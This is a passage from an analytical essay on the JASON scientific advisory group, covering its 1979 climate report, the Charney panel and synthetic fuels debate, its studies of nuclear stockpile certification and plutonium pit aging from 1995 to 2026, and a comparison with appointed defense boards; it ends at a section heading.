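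Members who had no part in the barrier still bore some responsibility for it, though. JASON's advice carried weight partly because of its members' reputations, so a famous physicist who stayed on lent some credibility to studies written by others. In 2006, Panofsky, himself a Jason, thought that physicists who advised on defense while trying to stay independent still faced a conflict of values.

Vietnam offers little support for the claim that advisers can influence policy from inside. McNamara took up the barrier, which gave him something new to try, but the bombing continued despite the finding that it had failed, and the nuclear report drew no official reaction. The resignations had no visible effect on the war either, which weakens the argument for leaving.

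The barrier's designers wanted the bombing to end, and they suspected that officials would add the barrier to what the military was already doing. They did not take the middle course between silence and resignation, which was to write that the barrier was worth building only if the bombing of the North stopped. McNamara might have ignored the condition, but he could not then have claimed their support for both the barrier and the bombing. The members would also have had an answer to their critics when the Pentagon Papers came out.

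## The 1979 report on carbon dioxide and climate

In April 1979, eleven Jasons led by the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald completed a report for the Department of Energy on how burning fossil fuels would affect the climate. *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel et al., 1979) predicted that the world would warm by 2 to 3 degrees Celsius by the middle of the twenty-first century, and by three or four times as much near the poles. Its physics has held up well. The report helped bring about a better-known assessment by the National Academy of Sciences within months, but it had almost no effect on energy policy.

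The members seem to have chosen the subject themselves. In the spring of 1977 a group of them met for two days at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and their first climate study had no sponsor, according to Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*. But Barbat (1979), in *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, cited an unpublished JASON report from July 1977 as a Department of Energy document, and the 1979 report has a department contract number on its cover. The members probably became interested first and found a sponsor soon afterward. The department had good reason to pay, since President Carter wanted the country to burn more coal and less imported oil.

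Few of the eleven were climate specialists. MacDonald had worked on the subject for years, Walter Munk was an oceanographer, and William Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The group thanked a long list of outside scientists whose knowledge of the field, they wrote, "far exceeds that of the contributors to this report." They also admitted that, as physicists, they would have been glad to show that biology didn't matter. Three biologists persuaded them that it did, and they made the role of plants and soils their first research priority.

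### How the model worked

The simplest calculations in the report balance the sunlight reaching the Earth against the heat the Earth radiates to space. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of that heat, so the surface must warm until as much escapes as before. Joseph Chamberlain treated the atmosphere as absorbing all infrared wavelengths equally and got 2.8 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. John Vesecky divided the infrared into nine bands and got 3.8 degrees.

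Henry Abarbanel's JASON Climate Model added the flow of heat from the equator toward the poles. It has a single temperature for each latitude, averaged over land and sea. The heat escaping to space, in watts per square meter, is A + B × T, where T is the surface temperature in degrees Celsius. Satellite measurements suggested values of about 211.2 for A and 1.55 for B. At an average temperature of 14 degrees, the Earth would radiate 232.9 watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide lowers A to 207.7 and B to 1.524, so the Earth must warm to about 16.5 degrees to radiate the same amount. Abarbanel put the average warming at 2.4 degrees.

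Most of the warming near the poles came from the loss of ice. The model puts permanent ice wherever the average temperature is below −10 degrees, and this ice reflects 62 percent of the sunlight, about twice the Earth's average. Abarbanel adjusted the rate of heat flow until the edge of the ice fell at 72 degrees latitude, roughly where it was in the 1970s. When he doubled the carbon dioxide, the ice retreated to the pole and the darker surface absorbed much more sunlight. The poles warmed by 10 to 12 degrees and the equator by only 0.7.

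MacDonald and colleagues acknowledged that their model handled clouds poorly and ignored the differences between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. Oscar Rothaus, who reviewed models of this type for the report, warned that their predictions were "highly suspect" unless someone could show that the heat-flow constant would stay the same in a different climate. William Nierenberg tested a similar model and found that changing the outgoing heat by half a percent could melt all its ice. He concluded that if such models had any validity, something in the real climate must be damping these swings.

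### How the forecasts compare with the present

The estimate of average warming was good. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, put the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3 degrees, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. The JASON model's 2.4 is just below that range, and the results of the two simpler calculations are within it.

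The projected date for carbon dioxide to double was much too early. MacDonald and colleagues calculated that it would rise from 332 parts per million to 664 by about 2035 if fuel use kept growing by 4.3 percent a year, or between 2040 and 2060 if growth slowed. By 2024 the level was around 425. At the recent pace of about 2.5 parts per million a year, it would not reach 664 until about 2120.

Most of the error came from the JASON members' assumptions about fuel use. Growth of 4.3 percent a year would have put 34 billion metric tons of carbon into the air in 2025. They called this a probable upper limit, but their lowest illustrative figure for that year was still 14 billion, and the actual amount was a little over 10 billion. They had no special skill in predicting energy use.

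They also expected the warming to become noticeable later than it did. They thought human-made changes by 2025 would be small compared with historical variations, which by their own figures were around one degree. By 2025 the world had warmed by roughly 1.4 degrees since the late nineteenth century, even though carbon dioxide had risen more slowly than they expected. The timing was hard to judge in 1979 because, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite trend.

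The geographical detail is less reliable than the average. The Arctic has warmed several times as fast as the world, but the Antarctic has not, and the tropics have warmed much closer to the average rate than the model implied. The seasonal predictions in a follow-up report were even less accurate. In *The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1980) calculated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm Washington's latitude by 9 degrees in August and only 2 in February. Winters have since warmed faster than summers over much of the northern land area.

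MacDonald worried most about the West Antarctic ice sheet, which rests on ground below sea level and is held in place by floating ice shelves. He cited work by the glaciologist John Mercer suggesting that a little summer warming could melt the shelves and release the ice behind them. The sheet might lose a third to a half of its volume in a century, and losing all of it would raise the sea by five meters. The follow-up calculations a year later suggested that melting would take several hundred years, but the members did not trust them enough to rule out faster melting.

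The generalists did best on the global average because it depends mainly on the balance of radiation, which physicists understand well. A simple model could get it roughly right while getting the seasons and the tropics wrong. Other scientists had also done much of the work already, and the constants in Abarbanel's model came from published climate research. JASON's success is therefore weak evidence that its members could judge an unfamiliar risk that lacks such a theory, such as the risk from advanced AI that they dismissed in 2017.

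JASON's advice on research methods was less successful. Its members thought the large computer models of the atmosphere might be too complicated to show the underlying physics, and preferred models of intermediate complexity. Simpler models have remained useful, but the large ones became the main tools of climate forecasting. Climate scientists considered the JASON model too simple and did not welcome what they saw as a "little physics project" in their field.

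### The Charney panel

The Academy's check came within a few months. According to Climate Files, an online document archive, the request came from President Carter's Executive Office, which included the White House science office under the geophysicist Frank Press. Nierenberg and colleagues write instead that Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked the Academy for guidance after he noticed an article MacDonald wrote for the Washington Post in 1979. The Academy may have received both requests. MacDonald's public campaigning probably did as much as the report itself to get officials' attention.

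Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assembled a small group of climate scientists and oceanographers at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in late July. He limited them to the question of how well anyone could estimate the effect of carbon dioxide on climate. The National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) reported that the more realistic computer models gave 2 to 3.5 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group allowed for what the models might have missed and settled on 3 degrees, give or take 1.5. They looked for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none, but they thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades.

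The Charney study came from a five-day meeting on one question, while JASON's report had also covered fuel use, the carbon cycle and the effects of warming. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, was therefore generous in calling the study the first comprehensive assessment of global climate change due to carbon dioxide. But Charney's group had the relevant expertise and examined the large computer models directly, so its agreement with JASON was a real check by a different kind of scientist. Some members of the Academy's own Climate Research Board were still unhappy with the "hurried and irregular procedures" used to organize the study.

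Scientists and officials were interested in carbon dioxide before JASON's report. The president's science advisers had discussed the problem in 1965, and Charles Keeling had been measuring the gas in Hawaii for 20 years. In 1977 an Academy panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle suggested that the growth in fossil fuel use might have to be reversed if further research confirmed the danger (National Academies, *Overview and Recommendations*). This was a stronger statement on policy than any in JASON's report. IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, held a workshop on carbon dioxide and energy with two United Nations agencies in February 1978. The Department of Energy also had a carbon dioxide office, and JASON's members criticized its research plan for failing to set clear priorities.

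JASON therefore mainly affected the timing. Without MacDonald and the report, the Academy would probably have returned to the subject, but perhaps not in the summer of 1979, when Congress was about to make a large decision about coal.

### Synthetic fuels and the Academy's second report

In July 1979 Carter proposed an $88 billion program to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. MacDonald objected because these synthetic fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels they replaced. The JASON report estimated that producing 100 quadrillion British thermal units of heat, about two-fifths of the world's fossil fuel use in 1975, released 2 billion tons of carbon from oil, 2.5 billion from coal and 3 to 4 billion from synthetic fuel. In August MacDonald wrote to the Academy's president that the country should try to understand the long-term consequences before subsidizing synthetic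 fuel.

Congress went ahead with the Energy Security Act of June 1980, which set a goal of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992. To satisfy Ribicoff and others, the act also ordered the Academy to study carbon dioxide for three years. In April 1980, Press, whose office had wanted more scientific advice, had been angry about a draft government report that he thought exaggerated the danger. He called it "a serious disservice to the public" to raise widespread concern about something so uncertain. The synthetic fuels program ended in the mid-1980s mainly because oil prices fell, not because of worries about the climate.

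MacDonald and colleagues asked for more research and for "the continued attention of policy-makers," and Congress provided some of both, so officials did not simply ignore JASON. They did not recommend limits on fossil fuels in the report, although MacDonald argued against synthetic fuels elsewhere. A warning that puts the harm 50 years away and recommends further study is easy to accept without changing anything. MacDonald and colleagues could have compared the cost of delaying the synthetic fuels program with the cost of reversing it later, without claiming to know exactly how bad the warming would be.

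The Academy chose William Nierenberg to lead the new study. It appeared in 1983 as *Changing Climate*, with chapters by physical scientists and economists, and did not recommend immediate changes to US energy policy. In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of writing the summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concerns and emphasize the economists' views. They argued that he thought people would adapt easily to a warmer climate, and suggested that politics had influenced him.

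William Nierenberg's son Nicolas, his daughter Victoria Tschinkel and her husband Walter wrote the 2010 reply. They have an obvious interest in his reputation, but several of their points rest on documents whose dates are known. The historians had suggested that his work for Ronald Reagan's transition team helped him get the job, but the Academy formally appointed him in September 1980, two months before Reagan won the election. Economists were included because Congress had asked about economic and social effects. The family also points out that a remark of his about adaptability, which the historians presented as a response to the Charney report, came from a 1978 letter about something else.

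On whether William Nierenberg changed the message, they found no sign in the committee's minutes that he had repeatedly tried to dismiss the danger. The cautious conclusion of 1983 did not originate with him. They also note that an earlier Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling had concluded in the spring of 1980 that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Revelle and the ecologist George Woodwell, who was particularly worried about carbon dioxide, both served on that panel.

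The reply is less convincing as proof that the summary was balanced. Minutes may not record how a chairman's choice of emphasis shapes a final text, and busy scientists can sign a summary they would have written differently. The 1979 JASON report also says that warming would not necessarily improve living conditions everywhere, which the family takes as a sign that scientists then thought warming might be good on the whole. But MacDonald's overview of the same report warns of "stress and possibly disaster in some parts of the world."

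They also attribute to that report a statement that it was not the proper moment for far-reaching action. Those words are not in its abstract, overview or research recommendations. They may come from a later JASON study, perhaps *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980).

The evidence supports the family's account of how he was chosen and their claim that few scientists were calling for limits on emissions in 1980. It does not settle how much he influenced the report's tone. The historians' suspicion is understandable, since in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which became known for questioning the case for action on global warming. But his views may have changed, so his later work can't show what he intended in 1983.

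### Disagreement among Jasons

Two later chairmen of JASON, both physicists, publicly doubted mainstream conclusions about climate. William Happer, chairman in the late 1980s, argued that more carbon dioxide would benefit the world. Steven Koonin, chairman around 2000, argued in his 2021 book *Unsettled* that the science was much less certain than the public had been told. Freeman Dyson became a prominent critic of climate models, though MacDonald and colleagues had thanked him in 1979 for his "deep concern" about rising carbon dioxide.

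All of them knew the subject. Dyson and Happer co-wrote the 1980 follow-up, which repeated the estimate of 2.4 degrees, and Koonin worked on JASON climate studies in the early 1990s. They could agree on a calculation and later disagree about how far to trust the models behind it, or how much harm the warming would do. JASON has no collective position on such questions, so the answer a sponsor gets may depend on which members do the study.

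## Judging nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but it still has to certify every year that its warheads would work. Between 1995 and 2026, JASON repeatedly studied whether the country could do this with confidence. These studies are probably the group's best work for the government. They dealt with secret weapons that ordinary academics could not examine, and later evidence has mostly supported them.

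*Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh, 1993) traced the halt in test explosions to the Hatfield Amendment, part of a spending act for fiscal 1993. Since then the weapons laboratories have had to judge the stockpile from old test records, inspections, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In July 2026 Congress's audit office, GAO, still described the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, as working without explosive tests.

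A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. A little hydrogen gas inside the pit then fuses and boosts the reaction. The energy of the primary sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the power of a large weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the secondary fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. A modest loss of energy in the primary could therefore reduce the weapon's power by nearly all of its normal amount.

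About one plutonium atom in 30,000 decays each year, too few for the loss itself to matter much. But each decay also releases a helium nucleus and knocks nearby atoms out of place. Scientists worried that this damage might change the metal's crystal structure and cause cracks, or that the helium might form bubbles and weaken the metal.

### Margin and uncertainty

Margin is the amount by which a weapon's performance exceeds the minimum it needs. For a primary, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) defined it as the difference between the minimum expected yield and the minimum needed yield. Uncertainty is how far the real performance might be from the estimate. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) says a weapon passes its yearly certification only if the ratio of margin to uncertainty is above 1. A pit's lifetime ends when aging brings that ratio down to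 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secondary needs 7 kilotons from its primary and a new primary is expected to deliver 10. The margin is 3 kilotons, give or take 1. Aging lowers the yield by an estimated 0.01 kiloton a year, give or take 0.01.

| Age of the pit | Margin (kilotons) | Uncertainty (kilotons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 years | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
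| 100 years | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At 100 years this primary would probably still work, since the best estimate of its yield is 9 kilotons. Its certified life ends then because nobody could rule out a yield as low as 7 kilotons. If experiments then showed that the yield falls by exactly 0.01 kiloton a year, the ratio would not reach 1 until the pit was 200 years old, so the research alone would have doubled the pit's certified life.

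The lifetime also depends on how one combines the errors. Adding them, as the table does, assumes that both go the wrong way at once. If they are independent, the usual statistical method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a lifetime of 133 years. For a weapon that starts with a margin of only 1.2 kilotons, adding the errors gives 10 years and the other method gives 18. Hemley and colleagues warned about this problem in weapons with low margins, and thought the main task for such weapons was to manage the margins and uncertainties they had when new. In the example, adding 1 kiloton of margin would raise the more cautious estimate from 10 years to 60.

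### The 1995 study and the test ban

In the summer of 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and had to decide whether the treaty should allow very small nuclear explosions. JASON examined how much such tests would add to confidence in the stockpile. Sidney Drell chaired the study. Freeman Dyson, Richard Garwin and veteran designers from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, also took part.

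They reviewed the test history, margins and signs of aging of every weapon type that the country planned to keep. The evidence came from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. Drell and colleagues concluded that the government could have high confidence in all these weapons. They then considered what tests of different sizes could add:

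- Tests below 4 pounds of TNT equivalent, called hydronuclear tests, require such drastic changes to the primary that they would reveal little about small losses of performance.
- Tests of up to 100 tons show part of what happens before boosting, but the results could be misleading.
- Tests of about 500 tons show whether boosting begins. They would add some confidence, but only if they continued indefinitely, because their main use would be to check parts that factories remade years later.
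- Tests above about 10,000 tons might be necessary to certify the repair of a very serious fault, which the members did not expect.

An exception for small tests would therefore have allowed explosions that were of little use, or that had to continue indefinitely to be useful. Drell and colleagues judged a permanent ban acceptable provided the treaty let a country withdraw to protect its supreme national interests. They assumed that the United States would not develop new weapon designs and would keep funding stockpile stewardship, a broad program of research and maintenance in place of testing.

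JASON had reviewed the stewardship program a year earlier. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) complained that the Department of Energy had not asked which of the program's projects were essential or worth their cost. He also argued that Drell and many other members were too close to the department to be independent. His first point is convincing, since an agency learns little about its priorities from a general endorsement. The members' ties are less worrying in the test ban study, because weapon designers had traditionally wanted to keep testing and this group advised that they could do without it.

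The 1995 summary became public almost as soon as it was finished on August 3. On August 4, a senator quoted it out of context to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests in Nevada, although the members had found no persuasive case for such tests. The Department of Energy responded by giving the full text to another senator, James Exon, which in effect published it.

On August 11 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions, however small. He cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors that they could maintain the weapons without testing, so JASON was one source of advice among several. But its members had examined the exception for small tests that he was rejecting, and the designers' names on the study made it hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders. The United States signed the treaty in 1996. The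 Senate refused to ratify it three years later, but the moratorium on testing continued.

### How long plutonium lasts

The government had long assumed that plutonium pits would become unreliable after 45 to 60 years, according to ENN's *Study Shows Warhead Plutonium Long-Lasting*. Most American pits date from the 1980s, so on that assumption the country would soon need a factory to replace them. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against pit production, says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review. He added the requirement to the defense act for fiscal 2004, and JASON eventually got the work.

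NNSA had told Los Alamos and Livermore to estimate the lifetimes of the main pit types by the end of September 2006. It asked JASON whether the laboratories had found the right properties of plutonium to study, whether their experiments were accurate enough, and whether the resulting lifetimes were scientifically defensible. JASON's members heard briefings over two years, starting in July 2004, so the laboratories could change their research in response to criticism before they finished.

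The laboratories compared old underground tests of weapons with pits of different ages. They also examined plutonium from pits 15 to 44 years old and plutonium they had artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization. To speed up the aging, they mixed in plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the plutonium in weapons. They then used computer simulations to estimate how the measured changes would affect a primary.

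Plutonium proved surprisingly durable. Its atoms tend to move back into place after radiation displaces them, which repairs much of the damage. Metals in nuclear reactors can swell as cavities form inside them, but aged plutonium showed no sign of this, and calculations suggested that it never would. Older plutonium was stronger when scientists stretched it slowly, but explosives squeeze a pit extremely fast, and JASON's members could not tell how relevant the slow tests were to a weapon.

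Hemley and colleagues concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years." The rest fell short without a remedy, but the laboratories had clear remedies under way or proposed. Because 100 years was a minimum, most types might last much longer. People on both sides later dropped these qualifications and claimed that pits last a century. The finding covered only plutonium. When NNSA announced the results, it pointed out that high explosives age too and that parts can corrode.

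The American Physical Society noted that the finding cast doubt on the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the Bush administration wanted. The Federation of American Scientists thought the finding should make a huge difference to such plans but probably would not, because the program's real purpose was to keep a production base running. Congress did refuse to fund the warhead for fiscal 2008, though it also wanted to see a broader nuclear strategy first.

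More research seemed to strengthen the case. Nuclear Weapons & Materials Monitor (2012) reported that the laboratories had extended their estimate to 150 years, using natural and accelerated aging. Hemley and colleagues had recommended extending such measurements well beyond a century, so that estimates for a 100-year-old pit would fall within the measured range.

### Repairing old warheads or replacing them

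In 2009 NNSA asked JASON to compare ways of extending the lives of complete warheads. Engineers can replace worn parts with nearly identical ones, reuse pits and secondaries from other warheads, or build parts to a new design. They had mostly used nearly identical replacements, without changing the primaries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates was the most prominent supporter of new designs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*.

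Repeated repairs raised the worry that many small changes might add up to a warhead quite unlike the one that had passed an underground test. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) found no evidence that aging and repairs had yet increased the risk to certification, and concluded that similar repairs could extend warhead lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence." This weakened the argument that the country needed new designs to keep its weapons reliable.

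Adding certain safety and security features inside the nuclear part of missile warheads would still require reused or redesigned components. Whether those features were worth having was a separate decision.

JASON's members also pointed out that the military had changed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. They attributed the changes to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, not to aging. Still, a warhead can pass because the requirement has been lowered, so anyone reading a certification needs to know both the requirement and the warhead's performance. The members also warned that NNSA's program for inspecting stored warheads, on which confidence in old weapons depended, was becoming inadequate and that the laboratories risked losing expertise.

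### The 2019 letter

In the next request from Congress, a Senate committee asked for a new assessment of plutonium aging, but the subject was too broad for one summer study. NNSA, JASON and committee staff agreed to start with a short letter on developments since 2006 and decide later whether a full study was necessary.

JASON sent the letter on November 23, 2019. Its members saw no impending problem in the stockpile, but experiments had by then found some changes in old plutonium, and the computer models might not be valid for very old pits. They criticized the laboratories for giving aging research too little priority over the previous decade and urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible."

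They argued for hurrying because rebuilding the factories and training the staff would take so long that some pits would be 80 years old even under the most favorable conditions. Putting old pits in rebuilt primaries would not make them any younger. A government that waited for a clear sign of failure might be unable to replace the pits in time.

JASON did not recommend how many pits to make. In a letter forwarding JASON's findings to the Senate, NNSA (2020) agreed with them and described its own plan to make at least 80 pits a year during 2030. NNSA had adopted that plan in 2018, so JASON's letter could not have been the original reason for it. Officials still used JASON's letter as part of their justification, which was fair for the general need to make pits but not for making at least 80 a year.

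The recommendation suited NNSA, JASON's main supporter, which had just rescued the group with its emergency contract. Nothing suggests that the contract affected the recommendation, and the argument about construction time is sound whoever paid for it. But readers who already doubted JASON's independence would have found the recommendation easier to trust if it had not suited NNSA.

### What JASON found in 2026

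Congress ordered the fuller study in the energy and water spending act for fiscal 2024, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). By then NNSA had started a ten-year program of aging research, and Congress wanted JASON to report on the program's progress and what it could be expected to achieve. NNSA's *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026), an environmental study of its production plans, put the program's cost from fiscal 2022 to 2030 at over $792 million for experiments and $71 million for engineering and technology.

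The members did most of the work in 2025 and finished on March 25, 2026. They relied on information from the laboratories, a planning document on military requirements, and reports by an NNSA advisory committee. They wrote that before 2010, tests of plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no loss of the properties that matter to weapons. After that, some aging effects began to appear in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. Since 2021, researchers had directly compared new and old plutonium and found gradual changes.

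JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed problems "do not call into question present weapons performance." The laboratories were on track to deliver new estimates of margins and uncertainties for each weapon by fiscal 2030. The public summary gives no new lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the 2006 estimate of a century.

Most of the recommendations concern experiments. The government is building an underground facility in Nevada for subcritical experiments, in which explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A machine there called Scorpius will take X-ray images of the plutonium late in the implosion. JASON's members wanted such experiments to begin before fiscal 2030 if possible, and no later than fiscal 2035. But Scorpius had already been delayed by four years, to 2033, according to a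 letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). The 2030 estimates will therefore probably be made without the most realistic images of an imploding pit.

The members were also wary of some statistical methods. Engineers did not design the old underground tests to detect aging, so the tests differ in many ways besides age, and an analyst can easily mistake one of those differences for an effect of age. The members called such work "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and wanted outside experts to review it before officials relied on it for major decisions.

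They also recommended "establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" if aging causes problems later. This wording is much less urgent than that of 2019, but in the same sentence they told NNSA that it must prioritize both the experiments and production.

### Withholding and releasing the summary

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the production plans, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico requested the unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act. In July 2026 NNSA released it with both pages of text blacked out. The agency cited the exemption for internal deliberations, although the cover lists a different reason for the restriction, "Critical Technology." In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing findings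 that contradicted its program.

NNSA released the text on August 7. It contains no design details or frank remarks about individual officials, so it is hard to see what harm the agency had feared. NNSA's motive remains unclear, but the delay kept the findings out of the public debate when people could have used them. The comment period on the draft environmental study had closed on July 16, according to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). Lawyers for SRS Watch, which monitors the planned pit plant in South Carolina, and for other groups had asked for the summary ten days before the deadline and received no answer.

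The full report is still secret. Some of it must concern the weaknesses of particular warheads, which no government would publish, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much confidence the members had in each weapon type, or whether the summary left out a serious disagreement. The public could read the conclusions within a day or so of their completion in 1995, but had to wait 135 days in 2026.

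### How critics and supporters use the findings

Critics of pit production emphasize the finding on present performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argued that NNSA did not urgently need new pits to replace aging ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) compared "may be needed" with the stronger wording of 2019 and called the newer phrase hardly a ringing endorsement. The critics also believe the new pits are really for new warhead designs.

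Nuclear Watch New Mexico and SRS Watch are right about the lack of urgency, at least on the question of aging. Some of their other claims go further than JASON did. Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote that little, if anything, had changed since 2006, but JASON reported aging effects that scientists first observed after 2010. SRS Watch treated JASON's silence about the 100-year estimate as support for it. JASON's finding also concerns weapons as they are now, while a new factory is meant to deal with weapons decades from now.

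Supporters of pit production can argue for it without showing that the existing pits are faulty. In 2021 Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said that nobody could prove the pits would fail or that they would work, and he wanted to remove the doubt by making new ones immediately. In its draft environmental study, published before the 2026 summary became public, NNSA wrote that it needed more production capacity partly "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging." Supporters can now add that JASON's members recommended a production capability in both 2019 and 2026, even though they found no immediate danger.

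Mason's argument is weaker than it sounds, because experiments can also reduce uncertainty. It also ignores the uncertainty of a new pit, which a different factory would make and nobody could test in a full nuclear explosion. Supporters have a stronger argument about construction time. Liang reported that NNSA expected to complete the South Carolina plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, and that its own employees doubted the schedule. The main building alone will cost $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

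The extent to which aging justifies making new plutonium pits depends on how fast they can be made as well as when production starts. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) gave the age of current pits as 37 to 48 years. The government counted 3,748 warheads in the stockpile in September 2023. If it began making 80 pits a year in 2035 and replaced the oldest first, it would need about 47 years to replace them all, and the last pits replaced would be about 93 years old. If pits lasted exactly 100 years, the government could not start much later than 2035, but if they lasted 150, it could start half a century later.

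NNSA has also considered making up to 205 pits a year. At that rate it could replace every pit in about 18 years, before any of them turned 70, so aging alone is little reason to build that much capacity. This supports Spaulding and Asplund's objection to the larger plan, but their objection to 80 a year depends more on how long pits last and how many warheads the country intends to keep. JASON's public summary gives neither figure.

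### Why JASON was credible on this subject

Pit aging suited JASON because the members could define failure in numbers. A primary has to produce enough energy to set off the secondary, and everyone in the dispute accepts that standard. The members and an official could agree on what a measurement meant even if they disagreed about how much risk to accept. AI alignment has no comparable unit for the gap between a model's actual and required reliability.

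They also had a great deal of evidence. Hemley and colleagues noted that the underground tests had measured some important quantities to within 1 to 3 percent. The experiments on old plutonium could test explanations that did not depend on those records. Los Alamos and Livermore had separate research teams with a history of rivalry, so each had the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes in the other's work. JASON's members mainly judged whether the two laboratories had done the science properly, which is easier for a small group working in the summer than doing all of it themselves.

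JASON's members returned to the same subject over the years, which gave them more chances to notice mistakes. Six people who wrote the 1995 study also worked on the 2006 review. The Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* lists other JASON studies, including a 1999 study on remanufacturing weapon parts and a 2015 study on the changing stockpile. Plutonium pits age slowly enough for reviewers to return to them, but an AI developer may replace a model before a reviewer can return to it even once.

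Even with these advantages, JASON's members depended on the laboratories for almost all their data, and nobody has exploded a 100-year-old pit to check their conclusions. They are credible partly because they changed their advice as the evidence changed. They were reassuring in 2006, criticized the lack of research in 2019, and pressed less urgently for pit production after five years of experiments.

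Congress helped by asking for the reviews of 2006, 2019 and 2026. NNSA could not avoid the subject by declining to order a study, and outside groups knew there was a report to request. But ordering a study did not ensure that it was published promptly. The law that orders the next review could also set a deadline for releasing the unclassified summary.

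## Appointed boards and federally funded research centers compared with JASON

JASON's 2026 plutonium study depended on two other kinds of adviser. Los Alamos and Livermore, which supplied the measurements, are federally funded research centers with permanent staffs. JASON's members also read reports by an appointed board that advises NNSA. Officials choose the members of such boards, and the members usually keep their other jobs. The Department of Defense gets far more of its outside advice from boards and centers than from JASON.

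| | JASON | Appointed defense board | Research center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | Existing members | The defense secretary or deputy | The center's managers |
| Who sets the questions | Sponsors, after discussion with members | Senior officials, in writing, and sometimes Congress | Mostly the sponsor |
| Pay | A daily fee for a few weeks | Travel costs only | A full salary |
| Likely conflict of interest | Members' universities | Members' companies, investments and political ties | The center's next contract |
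| Access to secrets | Clearances and briefings for each study | Clearances and briefings for each study | Clearances and routine access to government and suppliers' data |
| Continuity | Members often stay for decades | Terms of one to four years, renewable annually | Careers, under contracts that sponsors usually renew |
| Publication | The sponsor decides | The law favors openness but exempts secrets | The sponsor usually reviews reports first |
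| How the client can end it | Let the contract lapse | Dismiss the members by memo or let the charter expire | Decline to renew, and lose the staff's knowledge |

### How federal law shapes a board

When Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, agencies had accumulated unnecessary committees, and lawmakers worried that companies were using private meetings to influence officials. The Act requires committees to have balanced membership. An agency must file a charter before a committee meets, and the charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it. The agency must also announce the committee's meetings and open them to the public unless an exemption applies.

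A government official must also attend meetings. Under the Department of War's *Charter* (2026) for its new science board, this official approves every meeting, sets the agenda and can adjourn whenever the public interest seems to require it. These powers make a government official accountable for the board, but they also prevent members from meeting to study a subject the department would rather avoid.

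Openness counts for less on a military board than on most committees. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a three-day meeting in May that was closed to the public. The secrecy was reasonable because the board met in Huntsville, Alabama, at an operations center for the Reagan Test Site, a Pacific missile range it was studying. The public still learned the dates, the place and the name of the official in charge, and the department publishes the members' names. Outsiders usually learn less than that about a JASON meeting.

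### The merger of the two main boards

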